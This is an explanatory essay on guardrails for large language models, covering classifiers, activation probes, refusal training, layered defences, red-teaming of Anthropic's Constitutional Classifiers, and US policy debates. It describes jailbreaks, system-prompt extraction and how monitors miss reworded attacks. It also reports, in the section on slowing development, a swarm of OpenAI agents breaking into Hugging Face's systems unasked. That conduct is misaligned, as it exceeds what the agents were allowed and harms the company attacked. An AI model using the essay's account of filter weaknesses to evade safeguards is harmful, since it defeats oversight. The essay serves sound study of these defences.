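# Guardrails for large language models as near-term policy: what they can and cannot constrain

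## What guardrails are and how each kind works

A guardrail is any restriction on what a large language model writes, what it does, or what people may use it for. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the network to predict enormous quantities of text, then trains it further to follow instructions. A model that can explain how a vaccine works or repair a faulty program can usually also give some help to someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a computer. Guardrails are meant to prevent harmful uses like these while still allowing the useful ones.

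### Two senses of the word

The word "guardrail" covers two different things. A technical guardrail is software around the model, or a tendency trained into it, that changes its output. The other kind is a written rule in terms of use, a contract or a statute. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, make much the same distinction between a guard that is a computation and a guard who is a person or an institution. They add that the presence of either one does not settle who is accountable for the results.

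A technical guardrail acts on every request, before any harm occurs, whether or not the user has read the rules. A written guardrail relies on people to enforce it, mostly afterwards, such as when a company closes an account, a customer sues, or a regulator imposes a fine. A contract that forbids a customer to use a model for surveillance does not make the model any worse at surveillance. Guardrails also differ in who can remove them. A company can usually rewrite its own terms of use, but both parties must agree to amend a contract, and only a legislature or a court can undo a statute. Whoever controls the machine or the weights can remove a technical guardrail.

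### One request through a hosted model

The technical guardrails available to a developer depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so every request passes through the provider. Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, and can leave off any safeguards the developer had added around it. Classifiers that monitor requests and answers are therefore an extra tool for developers who keep their models hosted, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out.

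A user might ask a hosted model to find a flaw in server software and write code showing that the flaw is real. Both the software's maintainers and attackers send requests like this, which are called dual-use because the same words can serve legitimate or harmful ends. As many as eight guardrails may apply to such a request.

The earliest guardrail is data filtering, which happens months before a request reaches the model. When a developer assembles training text, it can remove documents it doesn't want the model to learn from. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a multi-stage filter for material related to biological threats, which uses fixed rules and machine-learning classifiers to flag suspect documents. Most leading laboratories filter their data, but often only in basic ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection AI, lists the removal of duplicates,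 sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for particular harms to future work. Filtering would probably do little about a request for help breaking a program, since that takes mostly the same knowledge as writing one. Only further training can restore what a filter removed, and the developer controls any further training of a hosted model.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and then rewards it for preferred ones. Reflection AI trained a separate copy of Beam for safety and then taught the final model to imitate both that copy and a more capable one. Developers have to watch for both unsafe answers and needless refusals of harmless requests, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports progress on both with its GPT-6 Astra model. Refusal training is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts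 that get past a model's guardrails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. A user of a hosted model can get around refusal training during a conversation but cannot remove it. The developer, or anyone else who has the weights, can remove it by retraining the model.

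The provider, or a business that has built a product on the model, places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's request. These might tell the model to discuss only banking. Whoever writes them can also quickly delete them. OpenAI lists among its training methods an "instruction hierarchy", which teaches the model to rank these instructions above a user's. But the system prompt is still text that the model reads, and users can often get the model to recite it, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises putting nothing critical there.

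A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. OpenAI's list also has two simpler tools, blocklists of terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it used classifiers to detect three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by harvesting its answers. A flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. The flaw-finding request would very likely go to the older model. The provider can switch classifiers off at will, and Anthropic did so on launch day for a small group of customers, offering them the same underlying model with some guardrails lifted, under the name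 Claude Mythos 5.

Checking every exchange with a second large model takes a lot of computation, and can double the total if the second model is as capable as the first (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Their Google DeepMind paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describes a method that takes less computation, called a probe. As a model produces an answer, it turns each token, or fragment of text, into long lists of numbers called activations. The developer records the activations for many conversations that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, then fits a small formula, the probe, that separates the two. The probe scores each new conversation, and a score above a threshold triggers a block or a closer look. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation.

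A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines scores across tokens. The simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens, which diluted the signal on very long inputs so much that it missed 99% of harmful requests. A version that used the highest-scoring stretch instead missed 3%. Google has put probes of this family into Gemini. The researchers also tested a cascade in which the probe handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total, to a full language model. The cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with a probe first, followed by classifiers that need more compute.

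*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, 2026) describes a probe that updates its score at every token. It can therefore flag a harmful request, stop flagging while the model refuses, and flag again if the model later complies. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language model that read the text, with both set to flag at most 5% of a set of tricky but harmless conversations. The comparison probably favors the probe, which was trained on more than a million passages labelled under the same policy as the test. With one extra processor, the probe slowed the system by only 0.6%. As with classifiers, only the provider can remove a probe from a hosted model.

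Some misuse only shows up across many requests, so a provider has to keep records to detect it. Anthropic retains all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find such attacks. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as higher risk, and providers close accounts that break their rules. Only the provider can lift a ban, but a banned user may well come back under another name.

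A provider can also restrict access based on who is making the request. Under managed access, only vetted users get a model or its riskier functions, and the provider sets the conditions and can relax them. Claude Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, while its sibling Fable 5.1 went on general sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers with full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities included the US government and companies in an OpenAI programme for trusted users. Vetting is useful for dual-use requests because a server's maintainer and an attacker may type the same sentence, but only the maintainer can show that the server is theirs.

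The guardrails above apply to text, but a user may instead give the job to an agent, a model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or using websites. The agent may then run the flaw-finding code against a system. Guardrails for agents limit what they can reach. An agent may work inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions away from outside systems, with little or no network access. OpenAI also runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that appears unauthorized. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, the company may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues, so the user shares the power to override the stop. More generally, whoever administers the agent's computer, often the customer, controls the limits on tools and network access.

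### Missed harm and false positives

Every classifier and probe produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

In this invented example, a provider receives one million requests, ten of which are harmful. At its strict setting, the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones. At its loose setting, it misses 30% and blocks 0.1%.

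| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get through | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | 0.09% | 0.7% |

Even a classifier that correctly judges about 99% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones blocks some 1,100 harmless requests for every harmful one. Moving from the loose setting to the strict one stops two more harmful requests but also blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the two harmful requests could lead to the release of a pathogen, but it plainly isn't if they would have produced a crude insult. If a provider banned every account its classifier flagged, almost all the banned users would be innocent, which is a reason to treat a flag as grounds for a second look.

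This result comes from the rarity of harm, which the standard accuracy figures don't reflect. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar case in which a detector stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of harmless interactions pass. If one in every thousand interactions is an attack, 47.4% of the detector's interventions stop a real attack. In the invented traffic above, where harm is a hundred times rarer, that share would drop below 1%. One remedy is to check only at the moments that matter, such as a request to move money, where attacks make up more of the traffic.

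Google's researchers built this asymmetry into their choice of threshold by counting a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe they selected blocked 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short attack requests. It missed 42% of those that an automated attacker had reworded. It also blocked 6.7% of harmless questions about security, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary traffic, so it is most likely to wrongly block people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

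Amer and colleagues prove that better engineering cannot remove the trade-off for some policies. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything else exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would do damage when run, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever stop. The theorem covers infinitely many possible texts and sets no minimum average error rate, so a filter may still be very good in ordinary use. For agents, a monitor that sees each action and can stop it can enforce a ban on named actions exactly, which favours controlling what an agent can access over judging the text it writes. For everything else, they recommend that a rule state what error rate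 it tolerates and against what sort of adversary.

### Defence in depth

Since each guardrail sometimes fails, developers stack several so that an attacker must defeat all of them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that developers are adopting this strategy, called defence in depth, across training, deployment and later monitoring. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use an analogy from accident research in which each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up.

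How much protection extra layers of guardrails add depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the requests that get past one layer are no harder for the next layer than any others, then of 1,000 harmful requests the first layer lets through 100, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1. The stack misses 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the layers all fail on the same requests, the same 100 pass through all three, and the stack misses 10%, just as one layer would. Dung and Mai make the same point with ten layers, which would fail once in ten billion requests if their failures were independent and once in ten if they all failed on the same requests.

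Real stacks fall in between. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two kinds of guard, a set of 174 fixed text patterns and language models acting as judges, on 560 proposed agent actions that should have been blocked. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if they failed independently, but they missed 5.2%. On the same assumption, three Claude models with miss rates of 10.5%, 10.5% and 17% would have let through about one action together, but they let through 26. The fixed patterns paired with one judge did far better, missing 1.3% against a predicted 1.4%.

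Adding a different kind of guardrail therefore helps, but adding more of the same kind helps much less than developers might hope. The likeliest reason is that some cases are hard for every model, though Yang could not establish how much of the overlap this explains (estimates ran from 32% to 62%). Language models also resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models frequently agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. A different kind of guardrail must also be accurate to be useful, and the fixed patterns missed 53% on one set of actions they had not been written for. Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past the guardrails, whereas a determined attacker would look for requests that every layer misses.

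False positives also add up across layers. If any one of three layers can block a request, and each wrongly blocks a different 1% of harmless traffic, the provider in the invented example now turns away nearly 30,000 harmless requests. Requiring two layers to agree before blocking would reduce that number but let more harmful requests through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that the guardrails they stacked did not fail independently, and that the full stack refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from their separate rates.

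### How reliably guard models apply a written policy

Error rates can be measured only after someone has decided what counts as an error. In a deployed system, that decision is usually written down as a policy. A guard model, which is a language model used as a classifier, then has to apply it. Older guard models sort text into a fixed list of risk categories learned in training. Newer ones read the customer's own policy alongside the conversation, so a bank and a gaming forum can use the same model with different rules.

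*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tests this skill with 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and critical infrastructure. It pairs each conversation with three policies of rising difficulty. The first-level policy has about 16 independent rules. The second level adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter, for a total of about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules and rewrites everything in the vocabulary of an invented framework, so that the model cannot rely on its existing assumptions about safety. The model must name every rule that the conversation broke, typically five to seven. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it named exactly the right set.

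| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest overall on a measure that gives some credit for near misses. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, which OpenAI built as a guard model, performed far worse once rules began to interact. It recovered most of the loss when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context laid out, so its difficulty at the second level was mainly in putting a whole policy together. That method requires a separate check for every rule, which costs more to run. Common mistakes included reacting to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the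 speaker was denying it, and applying an exception because one phrase resembled its wording.

Exact matching is a strict standard. A filter that only has to block or pass a conversation can still do its job if it identifies only five of six broken rules. Few companies write policies in invented vocabulary, and models have improved since June. The second level is harder to dismiss, because real policies consist of exceptions and conditions.

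A smaller experiment points to the same weakness. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), who were proposing a rival design in *LPG*, shuffled the order of the rules given to a guard model called DynaGuard-8B. Its accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points, although the rules themselves had not changed. They then deleted only the rules that each offending conversation had broken, which made the conversation acceptable, but the model changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. A company that rewrites its policy therefore cannot assume that its filter will apply the new version.

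## The argument for guardrails first and the strategies that compete with it

Guardrails miss some harmful requests and block many harmless ones, but they may still be the right measure to take first, depending partly on the alternatives. In the American debate of late 2026, the three main alternatives are slowing the development of AI, regulating its uses while strengthening society's defences, and adding few new rules of any kind.

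### The five premises

The argument for guardrails first rests on five premises. Different people defend different ones, and some accept most of them while rejecting the conclusion.

1. Most present risk passes through providers who can intervene. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this claim about misuse in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, he writes, "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place" and how they test them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks Anthropic's precautions fall far short of what future systems will need, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

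2. Developers can deploy guardrails now, without new science. Providers already run classifiers and probes on live traffic. The AI company Imbue takes a similar view of written guardrails. Imbue's *Towards guardrails, not guidelines* recommends starting from existing laws, regulators and industry practices instead of designing new ones from scratch.

3. Guardrails cost little. The computing cost can be tiny, as it is for probes. Delay costs a company far more. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

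4. Developers and regulators can test guardrails and tighten them as models improve. Amodei wants the law to require testing and auditing. Imbue points to the car, which became much safer as manufacturers, insurers and governments added one protection after another.

5. Guardrails buy time for institutions and research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If guardrails prevent serious harm for a few years, legislatures can catch up, and researchers can learn to build models that need less policing.

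The low cost in premise 3 is mainly the cost of computing. It leaves out the harmless requests that a classifier blocks and the staff time that legal compliance takes. A commentary in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, notes that Amodei wants rules to spare smaller companies not working at the frontier, so he presumably doesn't expect compliance to be cheap for everyone.

Imbue's history of the car also shows that safety rules can be slow to tighten. Road deaths more than tripled between 1915 and 1925, but seat belts and padded dashboards entered the US federal standard only in the 1960s. AI developers release new models every few months, so a forty-year lag would make premise 4 useless in practice.

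### A bridge or a sufficient answer

People who favour guardrails disagree about whether something else must eventually join or replace them. Those who think so rely on premise 5 and must explain what will be built in the meantime. Those who think guardrails are sufficient can drop premise 5, but they need a much stronger version of premise 4, because guardrails would have to keep up with every later model, including models more capable than the people who test them.

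Amodei is among those who see guardrails as an interim measure. He thinks safety requires more than filtering requests. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes they can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards mostly work now, but he calls Amodei's view a belief in operational excellence and doubts that it will be enough for much more capable systems.

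Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc, two professors at New York University, come closest to treating guardrails as sufficient. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026), they regard hard guarantees from the technology itself as practically impossible, so they do not propose a later stage in which better science replaces rules. But their guardrails are mostly rules about how people use AI, so Dhar and Sedoc disagree with anyone who would rely mainly on the model's developer.

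A few years without a disaster would fit both views. To judge whether guardrails had served as a bridge to longer-term measures, one would also have to check whether laws and research had advanced.

### Slowing development itself

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that investing in prevention was not enough on its own. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

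Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

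This reasoning leaves premise 1 mostly intact, since OpenAI ran the agents and could have intervened. But it shows that filtering users' requests is not enough, because no malicious user had to ask for the attack. Amodei mainly disputes premise 5. He wants slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", which means that guardrails need extra time themselves before they can be relied on to provide more time.

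His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
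- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei rejected proposals for a slowdown in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He writes that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models do show how alignment fails, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is the strongest part of his case because it explains how to use the extra time, which earlier calls for a pause did not.

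In his November sequel, Amodei named five elements for a law. Three of them, risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, would fit easily into a guardrails-first policy. The other two would limit development itself. One is a general pacing of the frontier, and the other is a speed limit to prevent models from building better versions of themselves without human guidance. Lotz reports that, as a first step towards the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

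The political communication scholar David Karpf agrees with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race but not about who should control its speed. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also rejects Amodei's use of banking supervisors as a model for embedded evaluators. Banks heed their supervisors because a government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. The same objection applies to any guardrail that a company can switch off at will.

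Others want a pause. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told a conference in September that "now is the time to pause the most frontier development". Casar would leave most AI alone while Congress set up a federal safety agency. An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, makes the pause conditional on developers' tests of each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop the relevant work and notify the other developers, who would stop too. They would all resume only once adequate precautions were in place. This scheme relies on guardrails, but requires developers to show that the guardrails work.

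Four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They wrote that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. The plaintiffs deny premise 4, since they allege that the companies cannot prevent their own systems from causing catastrophic harm.

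The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists self-improving AI and the development of superintelligence among five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. To grant the full request, a judge would have to treat the development of such systems as unlawful in itself, a much larger step than penalising a company for a particular harm. The plaintiffs use the executives' own warnings as evidence, which may make other executives less candid. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

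Defenders of guardrails make several arguments against a pause, most commonly that other countries would not join it. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for AI bills, told the same conference that he supported "proper guardrails" but that it would be "extremely naive" to expect China to follow an American limit. A freeze on new models would also leave existing ones in use, and these would still need guardrails. Finally, a provider can adjust a classifier immediately, while a lawsuit or a treaty may take years.

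These replies work better against a freeze than against Amodei's proposal. He wants guardrails too, shares the worry about China and asks only for a slower pace. His disagreement with people who would rely on guardrails alone is about whether capabilities are growing faster than developers can improve and test the guardrails. If they are, each new model has weaker protection, relative to what it can do, than the one before it, and premise 5 fails.

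### Regulating uses and strengthening society's defences

Dhar and Sedoc start from the inconsistency of DBOT, a group of AI agents they built to imitate the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran values companies. If Damodaran values the same company several times in a day or two without new information, he gives the same answer each time, whereas DBOT's answers vary. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average, so for a share it values at $100 on average, about one valuation in three would be below $93 or above $107.

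They could reduce this variation but not remove it, and each new underlying model behaved in unexpected ways. When OpenAI made its model less inclined to flatter users, DBOT became more pessimistic about financial markets, presumably unintentionally. This is evidence against a simple reading of premise 4, because constraining one behaviour can change another that nobody was monitoring.

Dhar and Sedoc conclude that "we cannot regulate AI itself" and should regulate each use precisely. A 7% spread in answers may be tolerable in a valuation tool that a professional checks, and some variation is welcome in a program that designs houses. Such variation would be unacceptable in advice to someone in a mental health crisis. They suggest that rules for companion chatbots might require age checks, limits on the relationship, transparent reasoning and detection of users at risk, while rules for financial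 tools might require companies to disclose how much the answers vary.

Proponents of guardrails first draw on finance, where regulators fined many banks and brokers in the 1990s for failing their clients. New laws followed, and firms set up compliance departments to catch foreseeable harms. The analogy works well for businesses with customers, licences and reputations to protect. It is much weaker for a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write an attack, since compliance departments cannot oversee an anonymous attacker. Variation is also a different problem from misuse, because a model that gave consistent help with a poison would pass a test of variance and still be dangerous.

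In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and organisations were slow to adopt them. They argue that AI's abilities matter less than where people use it and how much power they give it. They conclude that society has time to adapt and should use that time to build resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from accidents.

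On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute premise 1. A persuasive email could be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, and a model asked to write one lacks the information to distinguish the two, because the harm depends on who receives the email and what happens next. They argue that the most important defences are therefore downstream, near the potential victim. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message regardless of which model or person wrote it. Their earlier essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), makes the same point. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

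Narayanan and Kapoor later found some common ground with people who expect faster change. In a 2025 article written with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, they endorsed transparency, auditing and reporting, and agreed that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Their claim that society has decades therefore depends on such AI not arriving abruptly. Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development, if correct, directly challenges that assumption, although faster progress in the laboratory does not necessarily mean faster adoption elsewhere.

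Defenders of guardrails can answer that usage records and vetting give providers more context than a single email reveals. Some attacks are hard to defend against downstream. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message in a second, whereas a vaccine against a new pathogen would take months at best. Many rules about use also need technical guardrails to carry them out, such as the age checks and risk detection that Dhar and Sedoc want.

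Guardrails can also serve as a temporary measure until stronger defences are in place. Imbue wants AI systems to find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them, and Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. On this view, guardrails slow attackers while defenders make repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection then applies mainly to governments that neglect the repairs because they assume the guardrails will hold.

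### Adding few new rules

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI and now chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, responded to Amodei's essay within days. He argued that companies that want to slow down are free to do so and should stop asking the government for anything in return. He also argued that product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, should discipline AI developers by making them pay for harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

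Sacks does not deny that providers can intervene, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he places responsibility for safety on them. He also says that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". White reports that at the September conference Sacks called talk of human extinction "the hoax" and said that existing rules already hold companies responsible for harmful tools. Vice President JD Vance similarly told developers "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", or else to build defences against Frankenstein.

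The best case for this position is that developers know their systems better than any official does. A regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter, while liability lets each company choose its own and makes it pay if it chooses badly. An approval system could also favour large companies that can afford the lawyers, and a mistaken rule could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Sacks therefore disputes premise 3 when it is applied to compulsory guardrails. He also sees no emergency that would make buying time (premise 5) so urgent.

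Trump's statements are less settled. According to Swenson, he has encouraged companies to police themselves while showing some openness to more guardrails. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he described AI as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. Reports differ on what he then opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's headline is *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Only the first wording would leave room for strict American rules.

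*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also called the alarm a political ploy by major companies and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The blogger Scott Alexander replies to charges of this kind in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Alexander adds that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere executive can still lobby for a law that happens to burden smaller competitors.

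Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability, but both deny that it can ensure safety alone. Mowshowitz's reason is that "the incentives do not line up". As a hypothetical example, suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1 billion. Liability gives it a reason to spend up to $1 billion a year on removing the risk, when society would benefit from spending up to $5 billion. The gap disappears for ordinary harms that the company can pay for, which is where Sacks's argument is strongest.

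Competition weakens the incentive further, because a company that slows down bears the losses while its rivals gain ground. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes accept those losses when no law requires it to. Even so, Amodei asks governments to require the other leading companies to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has.

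## Filters against help with biological and chemical weapons

No company could pay for the damage of an engineered pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers only a weak incentive to prevent one. Developers have nevertheless worked harder on filters against biological weapons than on most other guardrails. If developers can tighten guardrails as models improve (premise 4), they should be able to tighten these filters.

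The best-documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company introduced in February 2025 and rebuilt for 2026. They are meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, each of which works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Someone making a weapon needs good answers to a long series of questions, so one lapse by the model would probably not be enough, but a universal jailbreak could get them all answered. Developers search for such jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to defeat a system's guardrails in order to find weaknesses to fix.

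### The first version

The "constitution" in the name is a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow and forbid. The constitution in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) allows recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses this list to invent many requests and answers in every category. The researchers then translate some into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless questions from a contractor to teach the system what it should allow.

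Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, Anthropic can amend the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the model they protect.

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The company gave outsiders ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all of them. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype was impractical as a commercial product because it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power.

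Anthropic then tested a lighter version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that Claude's own refusal training had missed. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary users, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation than running it without them.

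In the same month, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried. The company bases its main figures on the 339 who got past at least one question, who together spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

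Anthropic argues that the public test was easier to beat than a real product would be. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying the recipe. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. The argument about the company's response seems right. The argument about the grader is weaker for a group with a trained chemist, who could judge many answers by reading them.

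### The 2026 version

In the first version, one classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer, so the design could miss exchanges that look harmful only when the two are read together. In further tests of this design, red-teamers made about 695,000 attempts and found 13 jailbreaks that *Constitutional Classifiers++* classes as high-risk. A high-risk jailbreak gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average.

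Two kinds of jailbreak that got past the filter also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker may therefore get worse advice than the model could otherwise give. But the difference between the two scores suggests that a better jailbreak could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks each new piece of the answer together with the request. It halved the rate at which red-teamers found high-risk jailbreaks but used 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers.

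To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the larger one. It screens all traffic and passes on roughly a tenth. Because it cannot refuse anything itself, its threshold can be very low without inconveniencing users. In the final version, the researchers replaced the small classifier with a probe, the small formula that scores a model's internal activations. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

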